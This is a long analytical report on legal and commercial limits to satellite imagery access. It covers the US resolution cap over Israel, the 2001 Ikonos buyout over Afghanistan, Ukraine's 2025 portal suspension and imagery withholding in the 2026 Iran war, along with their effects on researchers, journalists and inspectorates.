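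The Kyl-Bingaman limit can affect images of neighbouring countries that the law does not mention, and companies have little reason to test it. Joe Morrison, an Umbra executive, said in Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* (2023) that "nobody is going to push the limit" and that Umbra applied it to the whole of any image of Gaza, Lebanon or Egypt if any corner included Israel.

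Google was less cautious when it added Airbus images to Google Earth, blurring most of the Israeli side but leaving parts of the West Bank and the Golan Heights sharp.

### What an analyst can see at each resolution

Lowering the limit from 2 m to 0.4 m allows five times as many pixels in each direction, or 25 times as many for the same area of ground.

An object 10 m long and 3 m wide, about the size of a lorry or the housing of a large backup generator, covers 30 m². At 2 m resolution, each pixel covers 4 m², so the object fills 7.5 pixels. At 0.4 m, each pixel covers 0.16 m², so it fills 187.5.

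| Ground sample distance | Example | Pixels along and across | Total pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | US limit for Israel, 1998 to 2020 | 5 × 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 m | Airbus, Pléiades | 20 × 6 | 120 |
| 0.4 m | US limit for Israel since 2020 | 25 × 7.5 | 187.5 |
| 0.3 m | Vantor; Airbus, Pléiades Neo | 33 × 10 | 333 |

The Pléiades row overstates the satellite's resolution, because resampling a 0.7 m image to 0.5 m adds pixels but no new observations. The same is true of the Korean images, which are resampled from 0.55 m.

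At 2 m, an analyst might notice the lorry as a short smear but could hardly tell it from a shipping container or a shed. The archaeologists could record larger changes at that resolution, such as new buildings and the spread of farmland, but not small encroachments on ancient sites or looters' pits. In their coarsened American image of one West Bank site from August 2013, the ground looks undisturbed. An Airbus image of the same site from that November shows scattered round pits, probably dug by looters.

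At 0.4 m, the outline of the lorry is clear and an analyst could probably tell what kind of vehicle it is, though a person seen from above still fills only a pixel or two. NPR notes that a pixel is about as wide as the handlebars of a racing bicycle, and Korda said this resolution was enough to make out what was happening on the ground "at a pretty high fidelity".

An inspectorate could follow the construction of a data centre even at 2 m resolution, since a hall of 200 by 100 m would fill 5,000 pixels. Counting the generators beside it would be much harder, because units parked close together would merge in the image. At 0.4 m the inspectorate could probably count them, but it still could not see what was inside the building.

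### Effects on research and reporting

Archaeologists have documented the effects best, because they used the same method in countries with and without the limit. The EAMENA project records damage to ancient sites across the Middle East and North Africa, mostly from free images on services such as Google Earth. In late 2016 it received money to train specialists from the Palestinian territories and five other countries. Trainees from Jordan and Tunisia had images with a resolution of about 0.5 m, while those from the Palestinian territories had 2 m images, which were of little use for finding or monitoring sites.

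There is less evidence that the limit hindered human-rights research. Human Rights Watch could not use sharp satellite images of Gaza in its reports, and Zerbini and Fradley think the limit was the most likely reason. Al-Shabaka argues that the limit also made it harder to document home demolitions and the growth of Israeli settlements. But organisations that knew about the foreign sellers could avoid the limit by using their images. The United Nations' satellite analysis service used Pléiades images to assess damage in Gaza in 2014, six years before the regulator accepted that such images were readily available.

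Journalists had the same problem until 2020, but the limit explains little about why they have lacked images since then. When war broke out in October 2023, Payload contrasted the few published images of Israel and Gaza with the many from Ukraine, and blamed the 1997 law. But Planet's sharpest images had a resolution of 50 cm, so the 40 cm limit could not have affected them. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, who studies satellite images, told NPR in November that sharp images of Gaza were about as available as before the war. He had noticed, though, that Planet now sent them to journalists through a separate folder instead of putting them straight into its catalogue. A company can also withhold images that the limit allows, as Planet did with images of the Middle East in 2026.

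The old limit may have had a longer effect on free maps. When EAMENA counted, Google Earth had 93 sharp images of the old city of Sana'a in Yemen, going back to 2004. It had 12 images of Gaza City for the same period, and only four were sharp, all added after the limit changed. EAMENA attributes the gap partly to the old limit, since there was little point in adding blurred images to a map, but that can't explain why so few were added after 2020.

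### The security case and its critics

Israel argues that sharp public images help its enemies choose targets. An Israeli defence official warned of a security risk when the regulator announced the change in 2020, according to Israel Hayom's *High res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020). The Times of Israel's *Israel reportedly worried as US allows higher resolution satellite imagery*, which relays a Reuters report, describes a fear that enemies would study sensitive sites and then attack them. "It's always preferable to be seen blurred, rather than precisely," said Amnon Harari, who headed Israel's space programmes.

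This argument was strong in the 1990s, when an armed group without its own satellites could buy sharp images from only a few sellers, most of them covered by American law. Brothers accepted that the limit worked while most imaging satellites were under American jurisdiction. It protects much less now, because a buyer can go to Airbus, and NPR noted that Hamas could also turn to Iran, which has launched imaging satellites. The limit's direct effect on Vantor today is to coarsen its images from 30 cm to 40 cm, which is still sharp enough for an attacker to find an air base or a power station.

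Israel's own mapping agency put good-quality images of the country on its website while the 2 m limit was in force, according to the University of Oxford, and critics also cite this against the limit. Al-Shabaka goes too far in concluding that the limit was "utterly pointless", because Israel can leave sensitive sites out of its own images but not out of an American company's.

The commercial objection is that, while foreign competitors sold much sharper images than the limit allowed, it sent customers to them and those customers still got the images. Al-Shabaka quotes a 2017 warning from the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, that policymakers needed to reconsider such restrictions as foreign companies caught up.

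### When foreign supply loosens a national limit

The limit in Section 1064 was meant to loosen automatically, so that American companies would never fall behind foreign competitors for long. In practice, it loosens only after a foreign company sells sharper images and the regulator recognises that it does. That recognition came about seven and a half years after the launch of the second Pléiades satellite.

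The same delay seems to be happening again. Airbus launched the first Pléiades Neo satellites in 2021, and according to EAMENA they photograph Israel and the Palestinian territories at 0.3 m. EAMENA says this should have moved the limit to 0.3 m, but that NOAA has been unwilling to reopen the question. Under NOAA's test, such images must also be readily and consistently for sale, and it is hard to see how NOAA could know whether they are without reviewing the market. Foreign supply in general is still improving. *Gold Rush* (Bingen, Gauthier and Chang, 2024) ranks commercial imaging satellites and puts non-American systems first in 7 of 11 categories.

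Nobody with much influence has a strong reason to press for a change. Israel would rather keep the limit. American companies would gain a slightly sharper product for one small region, at the risk of annoying the government that licenses them and buys their images. They have more reason to challenge the licence tiers, because a company that finds a comparable foreign product can win relief from shutter control everywhere. The Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs FAQ's* encourages companies to send in such evidence. For Israel, the 2020 notice invited the public to submit evidence, and archaeologists had done most of the work of gathering it.

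Other governments can also affect the American limit. In both reviews, the regulator refused to count images from satellites whose governments restrict how sharp the images sold can be. If France imposed such a restriction on Airbus, Airbus images would stop counting as evidence for a lower American limit. Since the law refers to what "is" available, the department could arguably tighten the limit again if foreign sellers left the market.

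An inspectorate could buy sharper images from a foreign company as soon as they went on sale, without waiting for the regulator to relax the limit. It could even buy them through an American reseller, if the reseller understood that the rule allowed this. Older images would be harder to replace, because the foreign archives that Zerbini and Fradley examined had no sharp images of Israel from before 2012, while American companies had been photographing the region for years. The 0.4 m limit also applies to archived images, so American companies may now sell sharper versions of old pictures that they once had to coarsen, if they kept the originals.

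## Governments as buyers: Afghanistan in 2001 and Ukraine in 2025

Governments are the biggest customers of many imaging companies, and a big customer can keep images from other people without a legal order. The US government did this in October 2001, when it bought all new high-resolution American commercial images of Afghanistan so that nobody else could get them. It did so again in March 2025, when it stopped giving Ukraine access to images that the US had bought.

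### The Ikonos contract

In 2001 the sharpest commercial images came from one satellite, Ikonos, with a resolution of about 1 m. Its owner, Space Imaging of Colorado, had been selling pictures to newspapers and broadcasters for $500 each, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A contract dated from 7 October, the day American-led air strikes on Afghanistan began, ended those sales to the media by giving the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA) exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the war zone.

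*Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, describes the terms in most detail. Space Imaging promised not to "sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the images to anyone else. The promise also covered all images Ikonos had taken of the region since 11 September. NIMA, however, could pass the images to other American departments, coalition armies and aid organisations. The contract also covered a second country, which *For Their Eyes Only* (Patterson, 2001) describes only as "undisclosed".

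The price was $1,912,500 a month, according to Aviation Week's *Shutter Control*. AFCEA adds that NIMA paid $20 for each square kilometre of imagery it bought. UPI (2001) gives a minimum order of 10,000 km², which would cost $200,000. That area is about 1.5% of Afghanistan and a twentieth of the 200,000 km² that Ikonos could photograph worldwide in a day, according to SpaceNews. If the monthly fee and the images were separate charges, as AFCEA's account suggests, about nine-tenths of the smallest possible bill was for exclusivity and priority rather than pictures.

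NIMA renewed the contract on 5 November for another 30 days and added the right to end it at any time. Its spokesman told UPI that the public would get no pictures before 5 January 2002. By late February the contract had expired and Space Imaging was offering the withheld images to everyone (Federation of American Scientists, 2002).

The purchase therefore delayed access to the pictures by up to five months, whereas an order to stop collecting images would have left a permanent gap. Even a five-month delay could keep inspectors from confronting a state before a building was finished.

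### Why the Pentagon paid

The Pentagon could have used shutter control instead, but the Radio-Television News Directors Association had said it would challenge the first use of that power in court, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*. The contract avoided a lawsuit and also deprived the press of its most likely ally, Space Imaging. An order would have cost the company its sales, whereas the contract paid it at a time when UPI described it as struggling.

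The Pentagon also wanted to use the images itself. An official told AFCEA that commercial images were useful because they were unclassified, so NIMA could share them with coalition partners. Jeffrey Richelson, an expert on intelligence agencies, estimated that the contract gave the Pentagon about 15% more imagery. *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone* (Lumpkin, 2001), the Associated Press article that first reported the deal, gave both explanations, saying that it provided an additional view of Afghanistan and a way to prevent anyone else from looking.

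Accounts differ on which mattered more. John Copple, Space Imaging's chief executive, told AFCEA that his company had started the talks. The two sides had been discussing large orders since August, and by 1 October the company had noticed that NIMA was buying huge volumes. According to Nieman Reports, the Guardian's Duncan Campbell reported that the Pentagon decided on about 10 October to buy everything, after news organisations had tried to order pictures of Darunta, where bombing had reportedly killed many civilians. Campbell reported that the Pentagon then backdated the deal.

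Both accounts could be partly true. Copple's account explains why NIMA wanted a volume discount and priority, but not why it needed to stop everyone else from buying. The backdating is more certain than the motive, because Copple himself said the exclusivity covered pictures taken weeks before the contract began.

### How critics and officials judged the purchase

Critics saw the contract as a way around the government's own rules. Robert Ménard of Reporters Without Borders called it "a way of disguised censorship". Nieman Reports compared it to "preclusive buying" in the Second World War, when the United States bought tungsten and other minerals to keep them from Nazi Germany. Mark Brender, who ran Space Imaging's Washington office, said it was just a "solid business transaction".

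The practical complaint was that outsiders could no longer check claims about bomb damage. The Nation's *Their Spy in the Sky* argued that a newspaper or human-rights group could otherwise have used Ikonos images to settle disputes about what the bombs had hit. An article in Creative Loafing Tampa claimed that the images could even show bodies on the ground. That is doubtful, because a person lying down covers less than one pixel at 1 m resolution, but craters and collapsed buildings would have been visible.

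Analysts could still check some claims, because the contract did not cover images taken before 11 September. The Pentagon released video of what looked like an effective strike on military jets at Kabul airport. Tim Brown, an analyst at GlobalSecurity.org, found an Ikonos picture taken 18 months earlier that showed the same aircraft, which were derelict cargo planes, in exactly the same positions.

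NIMA's director said the agency would probably not sign another exclusive agreement of this type, according to Aviation Week's *Future assured access agreements unlikely, NIMA director says*.

### The sellers outside the contract

The contract bound only Space Imaging, but journalists who turned to the French company SPOT Image found that its government had restricted sales too. France's defence ministry required the company to restrict images of the region from 8 October, a spokeswoman said in AFP's *French Defence Ministry Bars Sales Of Satellite Pics Of Afghanistan* (2001). The ministry became the only customer for pictures of Afghanistan, and the ban also covered SPOT's subsidiary in Washington. Reporters Without Borders said the ban extended to neighbouring countries, including Iran and Pakistan, according to Dawn's *France bans satellite images of Afghanistan*. As far as these accounts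 show, France ordered the restrictions without paying for exclusivity.

ImageSat, an Israeli company operating from Cyprus, kept selling images of Afghanistan. Globes' *ImageSat International selling satellite photos of Afghanistan bombing* reports that the BBC bought two of its pictures of bombed runways. The BBC's Andrew Steele said, "It is wonderful to get something independent, uncensored." The company charged $5,000 to $10,000 a picture, at least ten times the old Ikonos price, and its satellite passed over only every three days. Even this source was insecure, because an Israeli defence official said that Israel would agree to limit the sales if Washington asked, provided that somebody compensated the company.

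| Seller | Sharpest image | Who could get new images of Afghanistan in late 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Space Imaging (US) | 1 m | NIMA, and anyone NIMA chose |
| SPOT Image (France) | 10 m | The French defence ministry |
| ImageSat (Israel) | 1 to 3 m (accounts differ) | Any customer who could pay |
| DigitalGlobe (US) | 0.7 m | Nobody before early 2002 |

DigitalGlobe had launched its QuickBird satellite on 18 October but was still testing it. The Pentagon had already shown interest, and a company spokesman said DigitalGlobe would not object to selling the government its entire capacity over Afghanistan, according to Dawn's *Pentagon blocks news pictures to media*.

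The blackout worked because there was only one very good satellite, its owner was willing to sell, and the nearest alternative belonged to an ally with the same interest in secrecy. Some images still got out through the one seller that nobody had paid or told to withhold them.

### From exclusive rights to first place in the queue

After Afghanistan, NIMA signed large contracts that bought priority instead. SpaceNews reported that one with Space Imaging guaranteed the company at least $120 million over three years. According to a notice published by the Federation of American Scientists (2003), another contract, potentially worth $500 million or more, helped DigitalGlobe develop its next satellites and gave NIMA "priority tasking rights" and broad permission to share the images.

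When a government has priority, other customers can still order images, but only from the satellite's remaining capacity. A satellite can photograph only a limited number of places each time it passes over a region, so if the government orders images of twenty sites around a city, another customer's order for a twenty-first may wait for days. In a crisis, this could keep an inspectorate from getting a timely picture even if no official had considered the inspectorate. However, the customer may find a usable picture from another day in a large archive.

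### The suspension of Ukraine's accounts

In 2025 Ukraine's armed forces were getting many of their satellite images through Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD), an online portal of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), as NIMA is now called. According to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025), the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, also buys images from American and foreign companies. NGA distributes them through GEGD to more than 400,000 users, including people in over 55 partner countries. Maxar, now called Vantor, hosts the portal.

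*Ukraine loses access to satellite intelligence, but not completely* (Miroshnychenko, 2025) reports that a Ukrainian user tried to log in on the evening of 6 March 2025 and found his account suspended "at the request of the administration". (The article prints "6 February", apparently by mistake.) The next day NGA confirmed that it had suspended Ukraine's access, citing "the Administration's directive on support to Ukraine", meaning President Trump's pause in military aid and intelligence. This was not a limited-operations directive, and it did not tell any company to stop photographing Ukraine.

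Early reports were unclear about who had cut off Ukraine's access. The headline of DW's *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025) suggested that Maxar had made the decision. Maxar replied that its customer, the US government, had removed the Ukrainian accounts from the government's own programme. In a statement on 8 March, Maxar (2025) said that Ukraine was "not a direct Maxar customer" and that nothing had changed for its direct customers.

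Access returned on 12 March, less than a week after the suspension began. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) reports that this was one day after American and Ukrainian delegations met in Saudi Arabia and the United States agreed to lift the pause. The same article claims that the State Department had barred American companies from supplying satellite data to any Ukrainian customer, public or private. This is probably wrong, because several industry sources told Breaking Defense during the suspension that they could still photograph Ukraine and sell to its government. A month later, Breaking Defense's *Hell of a body blow* (2025) again reported that the Trump administration had not stopped direct sales.

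### What Ukraine could still get

Ukraine still had several suppliers. Its military intelligence service could order radar images from two ICEYE satellites bought for Ukraine and from 42 others in the company's fleet, Miroshnychenko reports. Ukraine had also been receiving ICEYE images through the German arms company Rheinmetall since October 2024, according to Janes. Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives satellite images from several sources* reports that Planet gave Ukraine access to its images and that some Ukrainian companies bought images from Airbus. An expert interviewed for the article said that, as far as they knew, other firms could even buy Maxar's images and analyse them for Ukraine.

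One of Miroshnychenko's military sources said that the armed forces needed "many thousands" of these images, and gave a price of $350 for a black-and-white image covering 25 by 25 km at 50 cm resolution. That is 56 cents per square kilometre, which seems too low. He may have meant 25 km², at $14 per square kilometre. At $350 each, 5,000 images would cost $1.75 million.

The portal was also more convenient than separate purchases, because units could order images quickly, at no charge, and share them with each other. According to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025), soldiers said the battle software that displayed the images had stopped working properly. An officer responsible for intelligence in Russia's Kursk region expected to lose some speed and accuracy but called the loss "not decisive". A soldier near Pokrovsk said his unit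 would use its own plans.

These accounts come from only a few people in the first days. Ukraine was also better prepared than most customers would be. Miroshnychenko's sources said the United States had been limiting intelligence for long-range drone strikes since before Trump's election, so the military had already been looking for other suppliers. A customer that relied on the portal alone would have lost its whole supply of imagery at once.

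### A government's contract and a customer's own

Ukraine had no contract with Maxar for the images it saw in GEGD. The US government had ordered and paid for them, and it decided which partners could log in. Maxar could therefore close Ukraine's accounts without breaching a contract with Ukraine.

Cutting off a customer with its own contract is harder and more visible than closing an account. The licensing state would need to use its legal powers, buy up the images or persuade the company to stop supplying the customer. The company would have to weigh that request against its contract, other customers' trust and possible claims for damages. This protection has limits, since an American directive overrides private contracts and a contract may let the seller refuse orders.

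An inspectorate that accepted free access through a member state's portal would be in Ukraine's position. That member could cut off the images during a dispute unrelated to inspections and restore them once it got what it wanted. It could also see which places the inspectors looked at, if the portal records their searches and orders.

### Could a government buy everything in 2026?

Space Imaging's chief executive already expected foreign competitors to end the conditions that made the Ikonos deal possible. The American market now includes Vantor, Planet, BlackSky, Umbra, Capella and smaller sellers such as Satellogic. Foreign sources include Airbus, ICEYE, South Korean satellites and Chinese companies.

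The cost would not stop the US government. According to Sci-Tech Today's *Planet Labs Q2 Fiscal 2027 Earnings* (2026), Planet had revenue of $116.1 million in the three months to July 2026, or about $39 million a month. BlackSky, which operates a fleet of optical satellites, had revenue of about $9 million a month in 2025. Replacing both companies' entire revenue for a month would cost about $48 million, roughly 25 times the Ikonos fee. Exclusive rights to one region should cost less, though the companies would probably charge extra for turning other customers away.

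Existing contracts would be a bigger problem. Planet had a backlog of about $815 million at the end of July, and expected to deliver about half of it within a year. Some of its customers will have ordered images of the region that the government wanted to close. Planet has also sold a foreign defence customer a reserved share of its satellites' time for a year, for at least $10 million. The US government would have to work around such contracts, or pay the companies to break them. An inspectorate could protect its own access with a similar contract, if it could afford one.

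Foreign sellers would be even harder to persuade. Airbus and ICEYE could refuse an American offer, or accept it only with their own governments' approval. France might cooperate, as it did in 2001. China almost certainly would not cooperate if the aim was to hide American forces. Chinese companies sold images throughout the 2026 Iran war. Europe's free but low-resolution Copernicus images would also remain available.

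A government is therefore unlikely to black out all imagery today by buying it, but it might manage a narrower blackout. A customer that needs 30 cm optical images has far fewer sellers than one that can use 3 m images. Among the main Western fleets, Vantor and Airbus sell images that sharp, and BlackSky's newest satellites come close at about 35 cm. A government could buy Vantor's and BlackSky's images of one site for a month, and persuade Airbus or the French government to withhold Airbus's images. Inspectors left with coarser images might then miscount the equipment beside a building.

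A government also needs no licensing power to buy exclusive rights to imagery, so any rich government could try it. The seller could refuse, and a company that depends on American contracts would have good reason to ask Washington first.

### How much the companies earn from governments

BlackSky's accounts show how large that dependence can be. They separate the US federal government from other customers, in a disclosure reproduced by edgar.tools:

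| Customer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $61.3 million (60%) | $45.8 million (43%) |
| Other governments | $38.0 million (37%) | $58.0 million (54%) |
| Companies and others | $2.9 million (3%) | $2.8 million (3%) |

Nearly all of BlackSky's revenue comes from governments, and three foreign countries supplied 46% of it in 2025. The company relies on a few customers whose loss would be hard to absorb.

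Planet depends less on the US government. Planet Labs' *Planet Reports Financial Results for Fourth Quarter and Full Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $308 million for the year to January 2026. Customers in the United States paid $123.9 million of that, or about 40%, according to the data service OpenCapital. They include companies and universities, so the federal government's share must be lower. Vantor is privately owned and does not publish comparable accounts. The budgets of NGA and the NRO are largely classified, so they do not supply the missing figures.

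Radar companies may be the most exposed to changes in government spending. Industry officials and analysts told Breaking Defense that the US government, especially the NRO, has been the biggest single buyer of commercial radar images since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Much of the money came from extra funds that Congress approved for Ukraine and Israel, rather than from regular budgets. David Gauthier, a former NGA official, warned that without those funds the government would buy only a small fraction of what American radar companies could supply.

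### Influence without an order

This revenue gives officials influence because they repeatedly decide whether to spend more. An NRO spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the agency funds its radar contracts in increments, with the first payment covering the start of the contract or one particular set of images. The agency can punish a company by not adding the next increment, without cancelling the contract or giving a reason. A company informally asked to withhold images will know this, so the official does not need to threaten it.

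The size of the contracts also matters to investors. Via Satellite's *BlackSky's Growth Contracts in 2025 for Second Year* (2026) describes uncertainty about government spending as one of the main concerns for the company's prospects, even though Congress had just approved money for the NRO's programme for buying optical images. A company in that position might lose more from a rumour that it had annoyed the NRO than from refusing an inspectorate's order.

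American radar companies need the government's permission as well as its money. In 2025, export rules barred them from selling foreign customers radar satellites with a bandwidth above 300 MHz, while foreign competitors offered 1,200 MHz. Bandwidth determines how far apart two objects must be along the radar beam to appear separately in the image. This distance is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, or about 50 cm at 300 MHz and 12.5 cm at 1,200 MHz. American companies could sell the sharper images abroad but not the satellites that take them, and they were asking the State Department to relax the rule. The department can also demand a limited-operations directive.

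Either this influence has not always determined what companies do, or officials have not always tried to use it. In March 2025, American companies could keep selling directly to Ukraine while Washington withheld its own images to pressure Kyiv. In 2026, by contrast, Planet withheld images of the Middle East after a government request, although most of its revenue came from abroad.

Foreign customers give imagery companies a reason to resist Washington, because a company known for obeying it is a risky supplier for everyone else. The suspension of Ukraine's accounts "sent shivers through European defense circles", Breaking Defense reported. It probably also strengthened European governments' wish to own satellites instead of buying American imagery. Three weeks after the suspension began, ICEYE announced a contract with NATO's Situation Centre in Brussels.

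## Imagery withheld during the 2026 Iran war

In April 2026, Planet stopped releasing new images of Iran, the Gulf states and nearby war zones, except case by case. Vantor had already limited who could buy images of parts of the Middle East. As far as is publicly known, neither company was acting under a limited-operations directive. American companies were still restricting images of the region in December.

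### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. News organisations used commercial satellite images to show the damage, sometimes before the Pentagon had described it. CJR reports that on 2 March CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had just killed six American service members.

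Four days later, Planet began to hold back its images. It tightened the restriction twice in the following month:

| Planet's notice | New images | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Held for 4 days | Gulf states, Iraq, Kuwait and adjacent conflict zones |
| 9 March | Held for 14 days | All of Iran, nearby allied bases, the Gulf states and existing conflict zones |
| 4 April | Withheld until the conflict ends | All of Iran, the Gulf states and other active conflict zones in the region |

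CJR dates the 14-day delay to 11 March, but CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) and Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) date Planet's notice to 9 March. The later date is probably when the news spread.

The first notice covered the countries where Iran was hitting American bases but not Iran itself, which Planet added in full three days later. Iran and the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf cover about 4.2 million km², roughly the area of the European Union. In *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation thought this was the first time a company had withheld imagery of such a large region.

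The April notice also applied to images Planet had already taken, going back to 9 March, according to AFP's *US satellite imagery firm announces blackout on Middle East war pics* (2026). Under the 14-day delay, images taken up to 21 March should have been on sale by 4 April, so the notice probably removed almost two weeks of images that customers could have bought the day before. An inspectorate that had waited to find out which images it needed would have been too late to buy them.

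### Who could still get images

The March delays applied to new images in Planet's commercial archive, according to The Spokesman-Review. They probably did not affect government users with their own arrangements. Planet said it wanted to limit the uncontrolled distribution of its images (Bryan-Low and Roulette, 2026, *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, Reuters), and distribution to an army under a defence contract is more controlled than distribution to a newspaper.

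From April, Planet used what it called "managed distribution". It would release an image of the restricted area if it judged that the image posed no safety risk and that either the customer had an urgent, mission-critical need or the release was in the public interest. Planet promised to decide case by case, but neither its statements to customers nor the press reports mention a deadline for answering requests, a way to appeal, or how many requests it granted.

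Requesting images from Planet would have been awkward for an inspectorate even if the company had approved every request, because the inspectorate would have had to say which site it wanted to see and why. A company that consults American officials about its restrictions might mention the request to them, and the site could belong to the United States or an ally.

Vantor could limit who bought old images, as well as who ordered new ones, of places where American, NATO or other allied forces were operating or that adversaries were attacking. Planet's customers could still buy pictures taken before 9 March for comparison, but a Vantor customer might have no picture from before or after an attack.

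Vantor promised journalists in its News Bureau programme images of Iran and other parts of the Middle East without delay, but it has never given news organisations images of American or allied forces. CJR reports that most of the sharp pictures Vantor released to the media early in the war showed damage to Iranian sites, and that within days it also stopped its occasional releases from the Gulf. Even if all the pictures were genuine, they could mislead readers about the war because they mostly showed damage on one side.

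Less is known about the smaller sellers. BlackSky declined to comment to CJR, while Capella, Satellogic and ICEYE did not respond. But the American reseller Apollo Mapping said in a notice posted on 6 October, *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, that for the previous six months it had been unable to deliver sharp images or elevation models of certain "no-go" zones in the Middle East and of some places in Europe and North America.

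This fits the list in Rudich (2026), *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, a Russian-language summary of a New York Times investigation. The list includes gaps in the imagery of Edwards Air Force Base in California, Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan. American or British forces have bases in Djibouti, Cyprus and Crete, so the gaps there can be explained in the same way as those in the Gulf, but the gap in South Sudan is harder to explain.

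Outside the United States, Airbus continued to sell images to journalists. An Airbus spokesperson would not discuss the company's policy on the region with CJR, saying only that it complied with sanctions, export controls and other international rules. Other journalists bought European, South American and Asian images through resellers such as Soar in Australia, SI Imaging Services in South Korea and UP42 in Berlin.

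The images a customer could buy may have depended on the reseller. Apollo Mapping sells images from both Airbus and Vantor, so it should have been able to offer Airbus images of many places for which American companies had restricted theirs. Either Airbus also restricted some areas, or Apollo applied the restrictions more widely than it had to, as American retailers once did with images of Israel.

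### What was still restricted in December

On 5 July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had resumed supplying Middle East imagery. Four days later, Rudich's summary of the New York Times investigation still described limits on sharp images of Iran and the surrounding region, so any restoration was partial or did not last.

In its October notice, Apollo Mapping wrote that the closed zones had shrunk significantly in recent weeks as tensions eased. Apollo has a commercial reason to encourage orders, but it also learns quickly when a supplier refuses one. In November, Abdel-Ghani summarised a New York Times video reporting that the restrictions had expanded to wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially stationed. The two accounts are compatible if the video was describing the expansion over the whole year.

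The latest reports confirm that restrictions continued but give few details. On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) described limits that Planet had imposed at the government's request, which also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that companies were restricting access to images of the Middle East.

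The restricted area was probably smaller in December than in April, but it still included parts of the Gulf, Gaza and southern Lebanon. Customers may have faced a delay in some places and a complete refusal in others. Some recent images were available, since Abdel-Ghani's article includes a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

Planet said it would withhold images until the conflict ended, but it didn't say what would count as the end. A customer planning to monitor a site in the region for a year therefore couldn't have known in advance which months it would have images for.

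### The security case

An attacker can use satellite images before a strike to find aircraft, radars or occupied buildings, and afterward to see whether the weapon hit and whether another strike is needed. Planet told customers it wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians. It also mentioned "genuine concerns" about the use of its data over Iran, according to CBS News.

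Iran was attacking bases across the region at the time, so the danger was real. Rudich relays reports that images from foreign satellites had helped Iran carry out deadly strikes on American bases in the Gulf. Some space specialists also thought Iran could be getting commercial images through other US adversaries, according to Ynetnews' *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* (2026).

However, there is no public evidence that Iran used images from an American company, and CJR questions why it would have needed them. Iran acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, and several news organisations have reported that it also received images from China and targeting data from Russia. Evan Hill, one of the Washington Post reporters who compared Iran's satellite images with commercial ones, concluded that the Iranians had "actually quite good targeting of their own".

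The lack of public evidence doesn't rule out that Iran bought American images through a middleman. Journalists would have trouble discovering such a purchase, and the US government might have secret evidence of one. American images could also have added to what Iran already had, since Planet's daily coverage makes it easy to notice when something has moved.

It is harder to say how long a delay the security argument can justify. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and that he doubted an indefinite hold added anything. He is largely right about aircraft, vehicles and ships, which can be hundreds of kilometres away by then.

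A two-week-old picture of a fixed target, such as a damaged radar station, still shows whether the attack destroyed it, and perhaps whether repairs have started. A longer hold could therefore deny Iran some useful information about buildings, although less if Iran's own satellite could photograph them. Inspectors need the same kind of information, because they are usually interested in buildings and would not mind a two-week-old picture.

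The argument is weakest for Gaza and southern Lebanon, since American forces are not officially stationed there. Planet said it also aimed to protect allied personnel, which could include Israeli troops, but that aim would justify restrictions wherever an American ally was fighting.

Some critics think the government had another motive. Lair guessed that officials wanted to avoid more embarrassing revelations about the war. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar who co-founded the satellite non-profit Common Space, thought they were restricting the public's view of it. The timing fits the critics' view and the official explanation equally well. The first delay came four days after CNN's pictures from Port Shuaiba, and the attack that embarrassed the Pentagon also showed that Iran could kill Americans at a base in the Gulf.

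### What outsiders could no longer check

Critics often cite the strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, in the first hours of the war. Iran says the strike killed 175 people. Planet's before-and-after images helped CBS News establish that the school was probably not the only target. They showed destroyed buildings in what appeared to be a neighbouring Iranian military compound, and a hole in the roof of another building. The Pentagon initially disputed that the United States had carried out the strike, but a preliminary assessment found that it probably had.

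The Minab strike took place six days before Planet's first restriction, so the restrictions did not prevent any of this. It is evidence of what outsiders would have lost if the same thing had happened in April. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent verification matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Even Planet's first restriction, a 96-hour hold, was longer than that.

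The restrictions had a more direct effect on reporting about American bases. The Washington Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iranian attacks had damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. The restrictions were meant to weaken Iran, but without recent images from Planet, the reporters had to start from pictures that the Iranian government had chosen to publish. According to CJR, recent Planet images would have made the count more precise and removed any doubt about whether the pictures were genuine.

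Other users lost images too. Samson mentioned people who follow the movement of refugees, assess damage or study agriculture. Abdel-Ghani listed investigations of possible war crimes, checks on the safety of refugee camps, and monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme. In Gaza, researchers had been using a tool developed in 2023 that combined public European images with sharp American ones. With only the European images, they could still find destroyed buildings but had trouble telling what a building had been or what weapon had hit it.

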